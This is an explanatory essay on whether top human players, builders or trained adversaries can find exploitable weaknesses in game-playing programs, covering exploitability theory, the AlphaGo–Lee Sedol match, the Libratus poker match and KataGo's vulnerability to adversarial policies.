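# Whether a Top Human Player Could Expose the Weaknesses of a Game-Playing AI

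## What it means for a game program to have a weakness

Computer programs beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker and many other games, but some of these programs lose repeatedly to a simple trick. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human.

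Researchers and players disagree about who is best placed to find such a flaw. Candidates include a top human player who can practise against the program, the builders in their own tests, a second program trained to beat the first, and an engineer reading the code. The answer depends on how the programs choose their moves and what should count as a weakness.

### How the programs choose their moves

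A traditional chess program has two parts, an evaluation and a tree search. The evaluation is a formula, written by people, that gives any position a score. The tree search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the formula that the chess program Stockfish used at the time in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It multiplied each feature of a position, such as material, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, by a weight and added up the results. Stockfish's search saved time by skipping any branch that provably could not change the choice of move.

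A formula like this misjudges whatever its writers left out. Search corrects the misjudgment only when the consequences arrive within the number of moves the program looks ahead. Feng-hsiung Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* describes how the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, responded to this problem. They wrote an evaluation term for every known weakness of chess computers and left connections on the chip so they could add terms when new weaknesses appeared.

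Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind took the human-written formula out altogether. Their program, AlphaZero, uses a neural network that takes in a position and gives out two things: a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. The search follows many continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that have a high probability, a good average value and few visits so far. (In Go programs, the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program searches.)

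The network learns by self-play, with the program playing both sides of every game. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, start out random. Training then adjusts them to bring the values closer to the actual results and the probabilities closer to the moves that the search preferred. AlphaZero lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, although it examined 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Until then, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, all strong chess and shogi programs had relied on hand-written rules of thumb. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* later announced a network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, which ran inside the same kind of search as before. The Stockfish developers deleted the hand-written formula in version 16.1.

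In self-play, the network trains on positions that come up when the program plays itself, so it gets little practice in positions the program avoids. Search may not make up for this, because it spends few visits on moves to which the network gives a low probability. However, Wang and colleagues expect self-play to have already found the easy exploits and taught the program to resist them, so any that remain should be hard to find.

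Poker needs a different approach because each player holds hidden cards. A program that bet only with strong hands would reveal when its cards were strong, so it has to mix its actions at random, in the right proportions. Its builders aim at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, explain how earlier programs did this for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Their builders shrank the game from more than $10^{160}$ decision points to about $10^{14}$ by grouping similar situations, then ran a form of self-play on the smaller game and translated the result back to the full one. The paper's own program, DeepStack, recomputes its strategy at every decision and uses a neural network to estimate what lies beyond the next few actions.

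### What a rating measures

Players and programs usually get their reputation from a rating. The best-known system, Elo, gives each player $i$ one number $r_i$ and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. On the scale used in chess, the expected score of $i$ against $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}$$

After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports a match in Fog of War chess, a variant in which each player sees only part of the board. The program Obscuro beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4, a score of 80%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 241 points. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding the same constant to every rating changes no predictions, as *Scaling Scaling Laws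 with Board Games* (2021) explains.

One number per player works if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats Bob will also beat the people Bob beats. But suppose Ann beats Bob in 75% of games, Bob beats Cem in 75%, and Cem beats Ann in 75%. If Ann and Cem never meet, Elo puts Ann 191 points above Bob and Bob 191 above Cem. It therefore predicts that Ann would beat Cem in about 90% of games, when she would actually win only 25%. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves by a similar argument that when results do not fit a single scale, the final ratings depend on who plays whom.

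*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites real violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess, the game for which Arpad Elo designed his rating system. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) adds that Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when strength is transitive. A high rating is still good evidence that a program will beat opponents like those it has met, but it says little about how the program would do against someone who plays in a way that nobody in the rating pool has tried.

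### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has a measure that does not depend on the pool. A policy is a player's complete rule for choosing a move in any position, including any random mixing. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Write $v(\pi, \sigma)$ for the average result of a player who uses policy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses $\sigma$. The best response to $\pi$ is the opposing policy that scores highest against it, and so leaves $\pi$ with the least:

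$$b(\pi) = \arg\min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma)$$

The value of the game, $v^*$, is what perfect play guarantees against any opponent:

$$v^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma)$$

Exploitability is the gap between the two, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set it out:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

When the two sides differ, as White and Black do in chess, exploitability is the average of the two sides' gaps. A perfect policy has an exploitability of zero.

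Rock-paper-scissors shows how a program's weakness differs from its record of results. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win scores one point, a loss minus one and a tie zero. Perfect play chooses each throw a third of the time, which guarantees an average score of zero, so $v^* = 0$.

| Opponent | Program's average points per round |
|---|---|
| Random, each throw equally likely | 0 |
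| Always rock | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.1 |
| Always paper | −0.1 |

Against constant paper, the program wins with scissors 30% of the time and loses with rock 40% of the time, so its average result is −0.1. No opponent can do better than that, so its exploitability is 0.1. In the long run, it breaks even against the random player and against a crowd of opponents whose habits balance out, so a league table would not reveal the weakness.

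The random player can't be beaten on average, but it also averages zero against everybody, so it learns nothing about their flaws from its score. To exploit the program's flaw, an opponent has to risk being exploited in turn. A player who always chooses paper loses every round to anyone who answers with scissors. As in the Go result at the start, an opponent can be very good against one program and bad against everyone else. The advantage also takes many rounds to become clear. By the usual formula for the spread of a sum, a player who always chooses paper needs about 275 rounds before the expected winnings reach twice the standard deviation.

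In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the three best programs for two-player no-limit hold'em finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested a simple exploiting method against the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones. The method tracks which cards the program is likely to hold, looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets after that. It won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of the four programs, whereas a program that folded every hand would have lost 0.75. The third-placed program was also harder to exploit than the second-placed one, so the competition had not ranked the two by how exploitable they were.

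Nobody can compute a true best response in a game of this size, so Lisý and Bowling's figures are lower bounds on what the worst-case opponent would win. A failed attempt to exploit a program proves far less, because the program may still be beatable. Limited to a few bet sizes, their method lost 536 thousandths per hand to a program that a full best response with those bet sizes could beat for 90. For the same reason, a program may still have weaknesses even if a human champion fails to exploit it.

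Moravčík and colleagues proved a bound on the exploitability of DeepStack's method. If the network's estimates are wrong by less than $\epsilon$ and the program runs $T$ rounds of calculation at each decision, its exploitability is below $k_1\epsilon + k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. The bound covers every possible opponent, which no series of matches can do. But DeepStack considers only a handful of bet sizes so that it can play at human speed, and the researchers acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

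### Imperfect play, a lost game and a systematic failure

In games that end in a plain win or loss, exploitability can fail to distinguish a strong program from a very weak one. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable, though the first is obviously the better player. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by measuring how much training it takes. This helps to separate three things that discussions of "weakness" often confuse.

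Perfect play in large games such as Go would take too much computation, so every Go program gets some positions wrong, and someone with enough computing power could always train a stronger program to beat it. Wang and colleagues did not want to count that as an attack, so they reported how much computation their opponent needed and looked for a cycle like the one between Ann, Bob and Cem. Such a cycle suggests that the winner is exploiting something specific about the loser.

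A single loss may mean very little. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program for an online war game that leads the human ladder under every rating its builders tried, but its record against the player whom the community regards as the best ever is 189 wins and 67 losses. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer. Good play in such games involves a lot of randomness, so a competent opponent will sometimes beat a program that made no identifiable mistake.

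A systematic failure is a mistake that an opponent can bring about on purpose and repeat. It is serious because someone can find it with little effort compared with building the program, and then use it at will. *VGC-Bench* (2025) gives an example from competitive Pokémon. It trained an opponent against its highest-rated program in each of four settings, and after 3 million training steps each opponent won about 100% of its games. One of the programs had won games against a human expert who had qualified for the world championships, but strong human players could also adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

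Hsu had seen something similar in chess. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, played at grandmaster level in tournaments, where it met each opponent once, but fell short of that in matches, where one opponent could learn its mistakes and "drive a truck thru the gaping holes". Hsu wanted a machine with very few weaknesses, and only ones that were difficult to exploit.

### Degrees of access

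Whether anyone finds a systematic failure also depends on what they can see and do. From least to most, the degrees of access are:

1. Watching games. Records show what the program did in positions that its past opponents reached, and nothing about the rest. They can still be worth a lot of work. In the 2017 match against Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, the four professionals went through the hand data every night, as *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) recounts.

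2. Playing. A player can steer towards positions of their own choosing, as often as the schedule allows. Obscuro's opponent had twenty games over two days and could study the first ten overnight. Niemeijer had twenty games over three weeks, with a bonus for each win.

3. Keeping a frozen copy, a version of the program that does not change while someone studies or plays it. The player can then try an idea a hundred times and come back to it next month. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, but he had no copy to take home. The Libratus professionals faced a moving target. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* describes software that analysed the holes the players had exploited each day and patched the top three overnight.

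4. Seeing the program's hidden cards or its evaluations. A folded poker hand normally stays secret, and a player who can look at it afterwards no longer has to guess which hands the program bluffs with. In chess or Go, the program's running estimate of its own chances serves a similar purpose, since a confident forecast just before a collapse marks the position that it misjudged.

5. Querying the network. The investigator can submit any position, including positions that no game has ever reached, and read the output. Lisý and Bowling's method depends on this, because it needs the program's action probabilities for each of the 1,326 two-card hands it might hold. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and note that it comes naturally to anyone who can run a copy of the program.

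6. Holding the code and weights, or white-box access. The investigator can trace how the network arrives at an output, and can change parts of it to see what happens. Wang and colleagues did not allow their trained opponent this much: it could query KataGo's network but had no direct access to the weights.

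## The view that a top player will find what the builders cannot

In March 2016 the South Korean professional Lee Sedol beat the Go program AlphaGo after losing to it three times in a row. Its builders at DeepMind, Google's AI company, said they were happy about the loss. *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that they had come to Seoul to test AlphaGo and "find out what its weaknesses were".

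AlphaGo improves by playing itself, so its builders can't easily tell where the gaps in its knowledge are, but a strong player might be able to push it into one. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, made this argument in a statement that the Korean news site beSUCCESS printed. He said weaknesses were hard to find "from internal evaluations alone", and that the team had "needed a creative genius to help us learn more".

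### The match in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player who completely surrounds enemy stones captures them. Black moves first, so White gets extra points to compensate, which in this match was 7.5. Like its successor AlphaZero, AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, but it learned from the games of human experts before learning from self-play. Lee had won 18 world titles, and Google described him as the best player of the past decade.

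| Game | Lee's colour | What Lee tried | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | An all-out fight from move 23 | AlphaGo |
| 2 | White | Safe, solid play | AlphaGo |
| 3 | Black | His usual fighting style, then a double ko | AlphaGo |
| 4 | White | Early territory, then a late invasion | Lee |
| 5 | Black | Early territory again | AlphaGo |

Lee seems to have looked for weaknesses from the start. A computer Go researcher at the University of Alberta (2016) suggested that his attack at move 23 of game 1 was a test of the program. AlphaGo counterattacked strongly but later made a mistake that put Lee ahead. He then faltered under pressure towards the end and lost. In game 2 he changed his style completely and lost again. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* quotes his reply when asked about AlphaGo's weaknesses: "Obviously I haven't managed to find them out".

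In game 3, Lee tried something more specific, a double ko. A ko is a shape in which the two players could keep capturing a single stone from each other forever. The rules forbid taking the stone straight back, so a player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. A double ko has two of these shapes at once. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver*, Silver recalls that Lee was losing when he started a fight "from nothing" and built a double ko, knowing that no Go program had ever handled one correctly. The DeepMind team wondered whether AlphaGo would fail, but it handled the position perfectly and won after 176 moves. That settled the match, although the two sides had agreed to play all five games.

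In game 4 Lee repeated the first 11 moves of game 2. The American professional Michael Redmond, commentating in Seoul, recognised the plan as *amashi*, a style in which a player takes territory early, lets the opponent build a large loose framework and then invades it. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond thought Lee had been trying this since game 2 without success.

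AlphaGo had a good position for the first half of the game. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone into the centre. According to Google's data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo's search largely passed over such unlikely moves, so it had probably looked at very little of the play that could follow. Its reply at move 79 was a mistake. Its estimate of its chances, which had been high, later fell sharply, and it began to play strange moves that lost more points. It resigned after move 180. Silver counts this as one of AlphaGo's delusions, DeepMind's word for a misjudgment of the position that lasts for tens of moves.

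Redmond called move 78 brilliant on the day, but after going through the game with the DeepMind team, he was convinced that it didn't work, as Garlock reports. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016) noted that the commentators Kim Myungwan and Haylee hadn't found a way to make it work against correct replies either. This makes the game better evidence of a flaw in AlphaGo, which had a good answer and missed it. If move 78 had won by force, AlphaGo's only mistake might have been getting into a bad position earlier.

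Game 5 shows how hard such flaws are to recognise. An exchange at moves 58 and 59 killed a group of AlphaGo's stones and looked like another blunder. According to Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Redmond thought AlphaGo had already made a mistake at move 48, similar to the one in game 4. Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the whole team was convinced AlphaGo was suffering from another delusion. They realised only in the last few moves that it was going to win, as it had predicted all along. Silver concluded that designers should trust a system once its judgment is better than theirs.

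*Game 5*, an official commentary by the European champion Fan Hui, examines AlphaGo's data from the game. The program's estimate of its chance of winning was 56% at move 26, hardly changed when the group died, passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% at move 144. Fan concludes that AlphaGo wasn't confused in the way it had been in game 4.

But these figures come from the same kind of estimate that had been far too high before the collapse in game 4, so they can't show by themselves that AlphaGo was right. The final result can't settle it either, because AlphaGo may have gone wrong and Lee may have failed to punish it. Fan thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to win the game outright, and that Lee then made a tremendous blunder at move 79, when he played safe with a group he would normally have pushed out into the centre. According to AlphaGo's own analysis, the outcome would have been uncertain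 if he had pushed.

### What Lee said he had learned

After game 4, Lee said he had found two weaknesses in AlphaGo: it had more trouble when it played Black, and it responded to unexpected moves as if it had a bug, the Macau Daily Times reports.

The evidence that AlphaGo was weaker as Black was thin. It had played Black twice in the match, winning once and losing once. Fan confirms Lee's impression that AlphaGo preferred White. However, that preference may only mean that the 7.5 points White receives more than make up for moving second, and it doesn't show an opponent any mistake to exploit.

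The second is closer to a systematic failure. It also fits DeepMind's finding that AlphaGo had rated move 78 as very unlikely. But knowing to play something unexpected doesn't help a player much. A strong program usually rates a move as unlikely because the move is bad, so a player who tries such moves at random will lose faster. Lee had found one surprising move in one position and had not worked out what other positions had in common with it.

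He also passed up the best chance to find out. The players would normally have drawn lots for colours in game 5, but Lee asked for Black, which gave AlphaGo the colour he thought it played better. Fan says Lee wanted to prove he could win with Black as well. The Associated Press story in R&D World's *Game Not Over?* (2016) describes this as choosing not to exploit the weakness. It was a brave decision by a competitor, but a tester would have taken White again and played the same opening.

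### The argument from expert judgment

The reasoning behind Silver's statement can be put as three premises:

1. Top players can sense which positions a program will misjudge.
2. They can steer a game into those positions.
3. The builders play worse than their program, so they can do neither.

If all three are true, a top player who is free to play the program will expose flaws that its builders would miss.

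Lee's record only modestly supports the idea that experts can sense where a program will go wrong, since he needed several attempts. The professional Yoo Changhyuk said that in game 1 Lee had made difficult moves to agitate AlphaGo, a tactic that works well against people but not against programs. The double ko was a better idea because earlier programs had failed at it, but AlphaGo worked differently enough that Lee could infer little about it from their weakness.

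Experts also see mistakes that aren't there. In game 2 AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, a kind of move Go players learn from childhood not to make. Silver recalls that people thought the operator might have put the stone in the wrong place, but the move helped win the game. Hassabis said afterwards that the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, while AlphaGo's estimate of its chances kept rising. When a program is much stronger than its critics, they may suspect an error because they don't understand the move.

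Lee had only five games in a week to learn how AlphaGo played, though. He had no copy of the program to practise against, whereas the chess champion Vladimir Kramnik could practise against Fritz before their match. Even so, the Korean professional Song Taegon thought by game 4 that Lee could read AlphaGo better than before. The low success rate in Seoul may be due more to the schedule than to the limits of expert judgment.

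The evidence that top players can steer a game is much better. Lee produced a double ko from a lost position, and he got AlphaGo to repeat an opening from three days earlier. Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) notes that he had made a key mistake in the earlier game and avoided it this time.

A match in July 2026 shows the same skill against a stronger program. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, played KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone head start and much more time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he had these advantages because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose an opening whose long, known sequence of moves fills much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves, according to Yangcheng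 Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the third game by 11.5 points, again by avoiding fights and playing for territory, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

Shin steered away from KataGo's strengths but did not expose a flaw. Yangcheng Evening News puts the value of his two-stone head start at about 17 points. He won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo gained ground in both of the games it lost. A player can steer a game well and still learn nothing about which positions the program misjudges, because the safest route to a win may avoid them.

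Builders almost certainly play worse than their programs. Silver had known since university that he would never become a master, and the first Go program he built with reinforcement learning beat him. His team couldn't tell whether AlphaGo was winning game 5 against Lee. But Lee was also weaker than AlphaGo, judging by his 4–1 defeat, so if being weaker than the program stopped someone from finding its flaws, it would have stopped him too.

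So the argument has to rest on a weaker claim, that a player must be good enough to survive until the flaw appears. An amateur who tried Lee's plan in game 4 would have been hopelessly behind long before move 78. The claim is plausible for a flaw that shows up only in a close, complicated middle game, but a weak player can exploit some other flaws. The program that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo beats it but loses to amateurs.

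Builders also have ways of finding flaws that don't depend on playing well. They can run thousands of games and see where the program's forecasts turn out wrong. DeepMind knew from its own data that AlphaGo fell into delusions in about one game in five, and Silver used that figure to predict the 4–1 score before the match. Lee therefore gave DeepMind an example, in a serious game, of a kind of flaw it already knew about. He also showed a way to reach it, which began with an ordinary opening and ended with one unlikely move.

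This suggests a more defensible version of the view. The player only has to give the builders a position worth investigating. The builders can then test whether the flaw is systematic by replaying the position, varying it and finding out how often the program goes wrong. DeepMind planned to work this way. Hassabis said that the team would study AlphaGo's mistakes when they got back to London, and Google promised several weeks of work on the games. A top player could be useful even with a low success rate, provided that someone investigates the positions they find.

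### Whether one win in five shows a repeatable flaw

Suppose that AlphaGo fell into delusions at random in one game in five, whoever the opponent was, and lost whenever it did. The chance of exactly one loss in five games would be

$$5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

and the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 0.67. Lee's result is therefore the most likely one for an opponent who did nothing to bring delusions about. It is also compatible with almost anything else. From one win in five, the usual 95% confidence interval for Lee's true chance of winning a game runs from about 0.5% to 72%.

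The details of game 4 are more informative than the score. AlphaGo's collapse followed directly from a move it had rated very unlikely, in a type of position that Lee had been trying to reach, so his win is less likely to have been pure chance. But his broader plan of taking territory early and invading late won only in game 4 and lost in games 2 and 5. Fan says that Lee played the first 16 moves of game 5 unusually fast, as if he had prepared them, so he had probably thought about how to repeat his success.

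A proper test would have been for Lee to replay game 4 against the same version of AlphaGo, varying his moves only when it varied its own. If delusions occurred at random in one game in five, the chance of three more wins in a row would have been $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, so three wins would have been strong evidence of a systematic failure. Nobody outside DeepMind could try this. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis said after the match that there were no concrete plans to release a version to the public. The next version won all 60 of its games against strong human players, but DeepMind had made it more powerful, so those games don't show whether the old one would have lost the same way again.

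When Lee retired in 2019, he again attributed his win against AlphaGo to a bug, saying that move 78 should not have worked if AlphaGo had answered correctly. He said the same kind of bug still occurred in Fine Art, a Chinese program that could give human players a two-stone start and hardly ever lose. "But when it loses, it loses in a strange way", he said, as quoted in Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires*.

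A month later Lee played HanDol, a South Korean program that had beaten five of the country's top players. He had expected to lose the first game even with a two-stone head start, but he won it. The Korea Times (2019) reports that commentators said HanDol had made some unusual mistakes, Lee's unusually defensive strategy had worked, and the critical move was again the 78th. He lost the other two games, according to the American Go E-Journal (2020).

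These cases suggest that Go programs of that period tended to collapse in odd ways, but they don't show that Lee could cause a collapse at will. He beat AlphaGo and HanDol once each, and lost the next game to each program.

### Hassabis's test for general AI systems

In July 2025 Hassabis proposed a similar test for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as matching all the cognitive functions of the human brain. Today's systems have what he calls jagged intelligence, meaning that they are very good at some things and badly flawed at others. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he suggests trying a system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do. He would also give a few hundred of the world's top experts in their subjects, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. If they couldn't find one, he thinks "you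 can be pretty confident" that the system is fully general.

How confident depends on how likely the experts would be to find a flaw if there were one. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the system has a serious flaw, and $d$ the probability that the experts would find it. If they find nothing, the probability that the flaw exists is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

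Suppose the probability that the AI has a flaw starts at $p = 0.5$. If the experts would catch nine flaws in ten and they find none, that probability falls to 9%. If they would catch half, it falls only to 33%, and if they would catch one in five, only to 44%.

The match in Seoul gives a rough idea of $d$ for a short test. After two games, one of the world's best players had looked for weaknesses and said he couldn't find any. If the match had ended after the third game, he might still have thought so. Yet AlphaGo was prone to delusions, a flaw that DeepMind already knew about and that appeared in about one game in five. At that rate, about half of all three-game matches would pass without a delusion.

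Hassabis's test would be much larger, and hundreds of experts working for a month would almost certainly find a flaw that turned up in one session in five. But they could miss flaws that appear only under conditions none of them thinks to create. Two hundred experts who all use a system in the normal way for their profession may add little to what the first twenty found. A mathematician who spends two months testing it with difficult proofs would have little reason to ask it an easy question about a picture. Cohen points out in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that programs far better than any human at Go have weaknesses that let people beat them. Hassabis also asks only for the absence of an *obvious* flaw, and it took a 1 in 10,000 move to expose the one in AlphaGo.

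The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, had the opposite worry, that a system as general as a human could fail the test. He thought experts would soon take its abilities for granted and concentrate on whatever it did badly, even though people have obvious limits too. Fridman suggested looking for a great achievement, like AlphaGo's 37th move in game 2. Hassabis would look for something like a new theory in physics, but also check that the system had no gaps in its abilities. Doing both is sensible, because AlphaGo played its most famous move three days before its worst collapse.

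## The view that the strongest programs leave a player nothing to find

Lee Sedol's win in March 2016 was the last public win by a professional against AlphaGo. Around New Year 2017, DeepMind put a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, on two online Go servers without revealing what it was. It won all 60 of its games against leading professionals. That May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

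Perhaps Lee played AlphaGo early enough to find a weakness. On this view, a top player can find weaknesses in a program that is slightly better than the best humans, but above some level of strength no amount of access helps. Facebook (2019) used this idea as a standard when it announced Pluribus, a poker program it had developed with Carnegie Mellon University, arguing that a program has mastered a game only if it still wins after its opponents have had time to adapt. In other games, programs had sometimes done well at first and then lost once people discovered their vulnerabilities.

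AlphaGo Master's record doesn't settle whether it met that standard. If it had still collapsed in one game in five, as the earlier version did, its chance of winning 60 games in a row would have been $0.8^{60}$, or about 1 in 650,000. So the problem had clearly become rarer. But most of the online games were fast, nobody had a copy to practise against, and Ke had only three games in five days. Professionals trying to win also tend to reach positions common in professional play.

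### Why a perfect program would be safe

In two-player zero-sum games, the view has a mathematical basis. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that a player who follows a Nash equilibrium and takes each side equally often can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. An opponent could read the code and weights of a program that plays this way and still gain nothing, because its exploitability is zero.

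Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon program that beat four poker professionals in 2017. Sandholm and Brown (2017) acknowledge in *Science AMA Series* that the program only approximates an equilibrium, because the game is too large to solve exactly.

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm tested their methods on smaller versions of poker in which they could calculate exploitability exactly. In one test, the opponent could make a bet of a size missing from the program's plans. When the program treated the bet as the nearest size it knew, a perfect opponent could win 1.465 big blinds per hand. When it worked out a new response to the actual bet, the figure fell to 0.119, which still left the program exploitable.

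A program can also become stronger in matches while becoming easier to exploit. Brown and Sandholm found that dropping the actions a poker program would rarely take tends to improve its results against opponents who don't adjust. It also makes the program more predictable, which helps an opponent who does adjust. The full version of Libratus therefore kept its rare actions in the last two betting rounds.

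The same researchers suggest that people learned to beat programs for the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft II because the training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. This makes the view more precise by tying a program's safety to how it was trained as well as how strong it is. But Brown and Sandholm also count AlphaGo among the programs whose builders tried to approximate an equilibrium. KataGo learned by a similar kind of self-play, and the opponent that Wang and colleagues trained beats it almost every time, so aiming at an equilibrium evidently isn't enough to make a program safe.

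### The Libratus match

Libratus faced people who were looking for its weaknesses. In 2015 Jason Les, Dong Kim and two other professionals had beaten its predecessor, Claudico, which made obvious bluffs that they learned to exploit. Les and Kim came back in January 2017 with Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Brown and Sandholm write in *Libratus* that all four ranked among the top ten specialists in the two-player game. They played 120,000 hands in 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh.

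The players had far more information than poker normally allows. At the end of each day, the organisers gave them a log of every hand Libratus had held, including those it had folded. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Brown as calling this "golden information", since a player usually sees only about a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals studied the logs together every night. They could also look for clues in how long Libratus took to act, while its builders had agreed that it would ignore the players' timing.

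For the first six days, the players seemed to be making progress. Libratus led from the start, but by the end of day six they had cut its lead to about $50,000 in chips. That night they agreed to reraise every hand, because they thought, based on the logs, that a reraise of a particular size would cause Libratus trouble. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* quotes Kim calling this a "crazy strategy we would never do online". It failed badly, although Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky.

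Libratus was ahead by about $750,000 by the start of the third week and by $1,766,250 at the end, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. It beat each of the four professionals individually. TribLive (2017) reports that the professionals never led as a group. They found no consistent winning strategy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*.

The contrast with Claudico is good evidence for the view. Two players who had exploited Claudico could not exploit the stronger program, even with two other strong players and daily logs of hidden cards. They were also willing to try strategies they would never have used against people.

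However, 20 days is a short time in which to test ideas at poker. The significance level that Brown and Sandholm report implies that the result of a single hand varied with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 14 big blinds. Suppose a new tactic wins $\delta$ big blinds per hand on average. The number of hands before the expected winnings reach twice their standard deviation is

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

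For a tactic with a large advantage of 10 big blinds per hundred hands, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n$ is about 78,000. The four players together would have needed 13 days to confirm that such a tactic worked. By the same calculation, luck alone would typically move the score by about $265,000 over six days, so their comeback may not have come from anything they had discovered.

The logs let them learn faster, because they could see directly which hands Libratus bluffed with. But they had to study the logs after playing about 1,500 hands each, two at a time, during the day. They also lacked the software that shows online players running statistics about an opponent. "Without the numbers, you don't know if you're being paranoid or not", McAulay said. They would put off changing their plan until they had looked at the data that night, which he thought cost them a lot of money.

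Tiredness probably made the players' losses worse. Financial Advisor reports that Michael Bowling, who led the team behind the rival program DeepStack, questioned whether people are at their best after playing continuously for nearly a month. Kim said towards the end that he had made many big mistakes out of frustration. By then the players had given up hope of winning and planned to rush through the remaining hands. More than half of the final margin came after the start of the third week, so much of it is weak evidence of whether a fresh player could have exploited Libratus.

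The prize money didn't encourage cooperation. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the four split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of them. A discovery that helped all four equally would have earned none of them more money. They shared their ideas anyway, but the scheme was a poor way to reward finding weaknesses.

### The overnight repairs

Libratus changed while the professionals were studying it. In the first two betting rounds, it normally followed a strategy calculated in advance, which covered only certain bet sizes. It might treat a $101 bet as a $100 bet, for example. The further a bet was from one of the covered sizes, the larger the error could be.

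Each evening, the program listed the bet sizes that the players had used in the first round. It picked three, favouring sizes that they had used often and that were far from any planned size. A supercomputer then calculated responses to them overnight. By morning, the program added each response to its strategy if the calculation had converged well enough. The process took about 3 million processor hours in all, half as many as it took to calculate the original strategy.

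In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the match, Sandholm described this as fixing the holes that the players had "identified and exploited". However, the published method took into account how often the players used a bet and how far it was from a planned size, and left out how much money they won with it. A repair therefore shows that the professionals had used an unusual bet many times, but not whether they profited from it. Nobody can work out from the list of repairs how many real weaknesses they found.

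The repairs make the match a poor test of what people can do against a fixed program. If the players discovered that Libratus responded badly to some unusual opening bet, they might have had only a day to exploit it. When an idea stopped working, they also couldn't tell whether Libratus had changed or the idea had never been any good. Some of them wrongly suspected that Libratus was adapting to their individual styles as they played.

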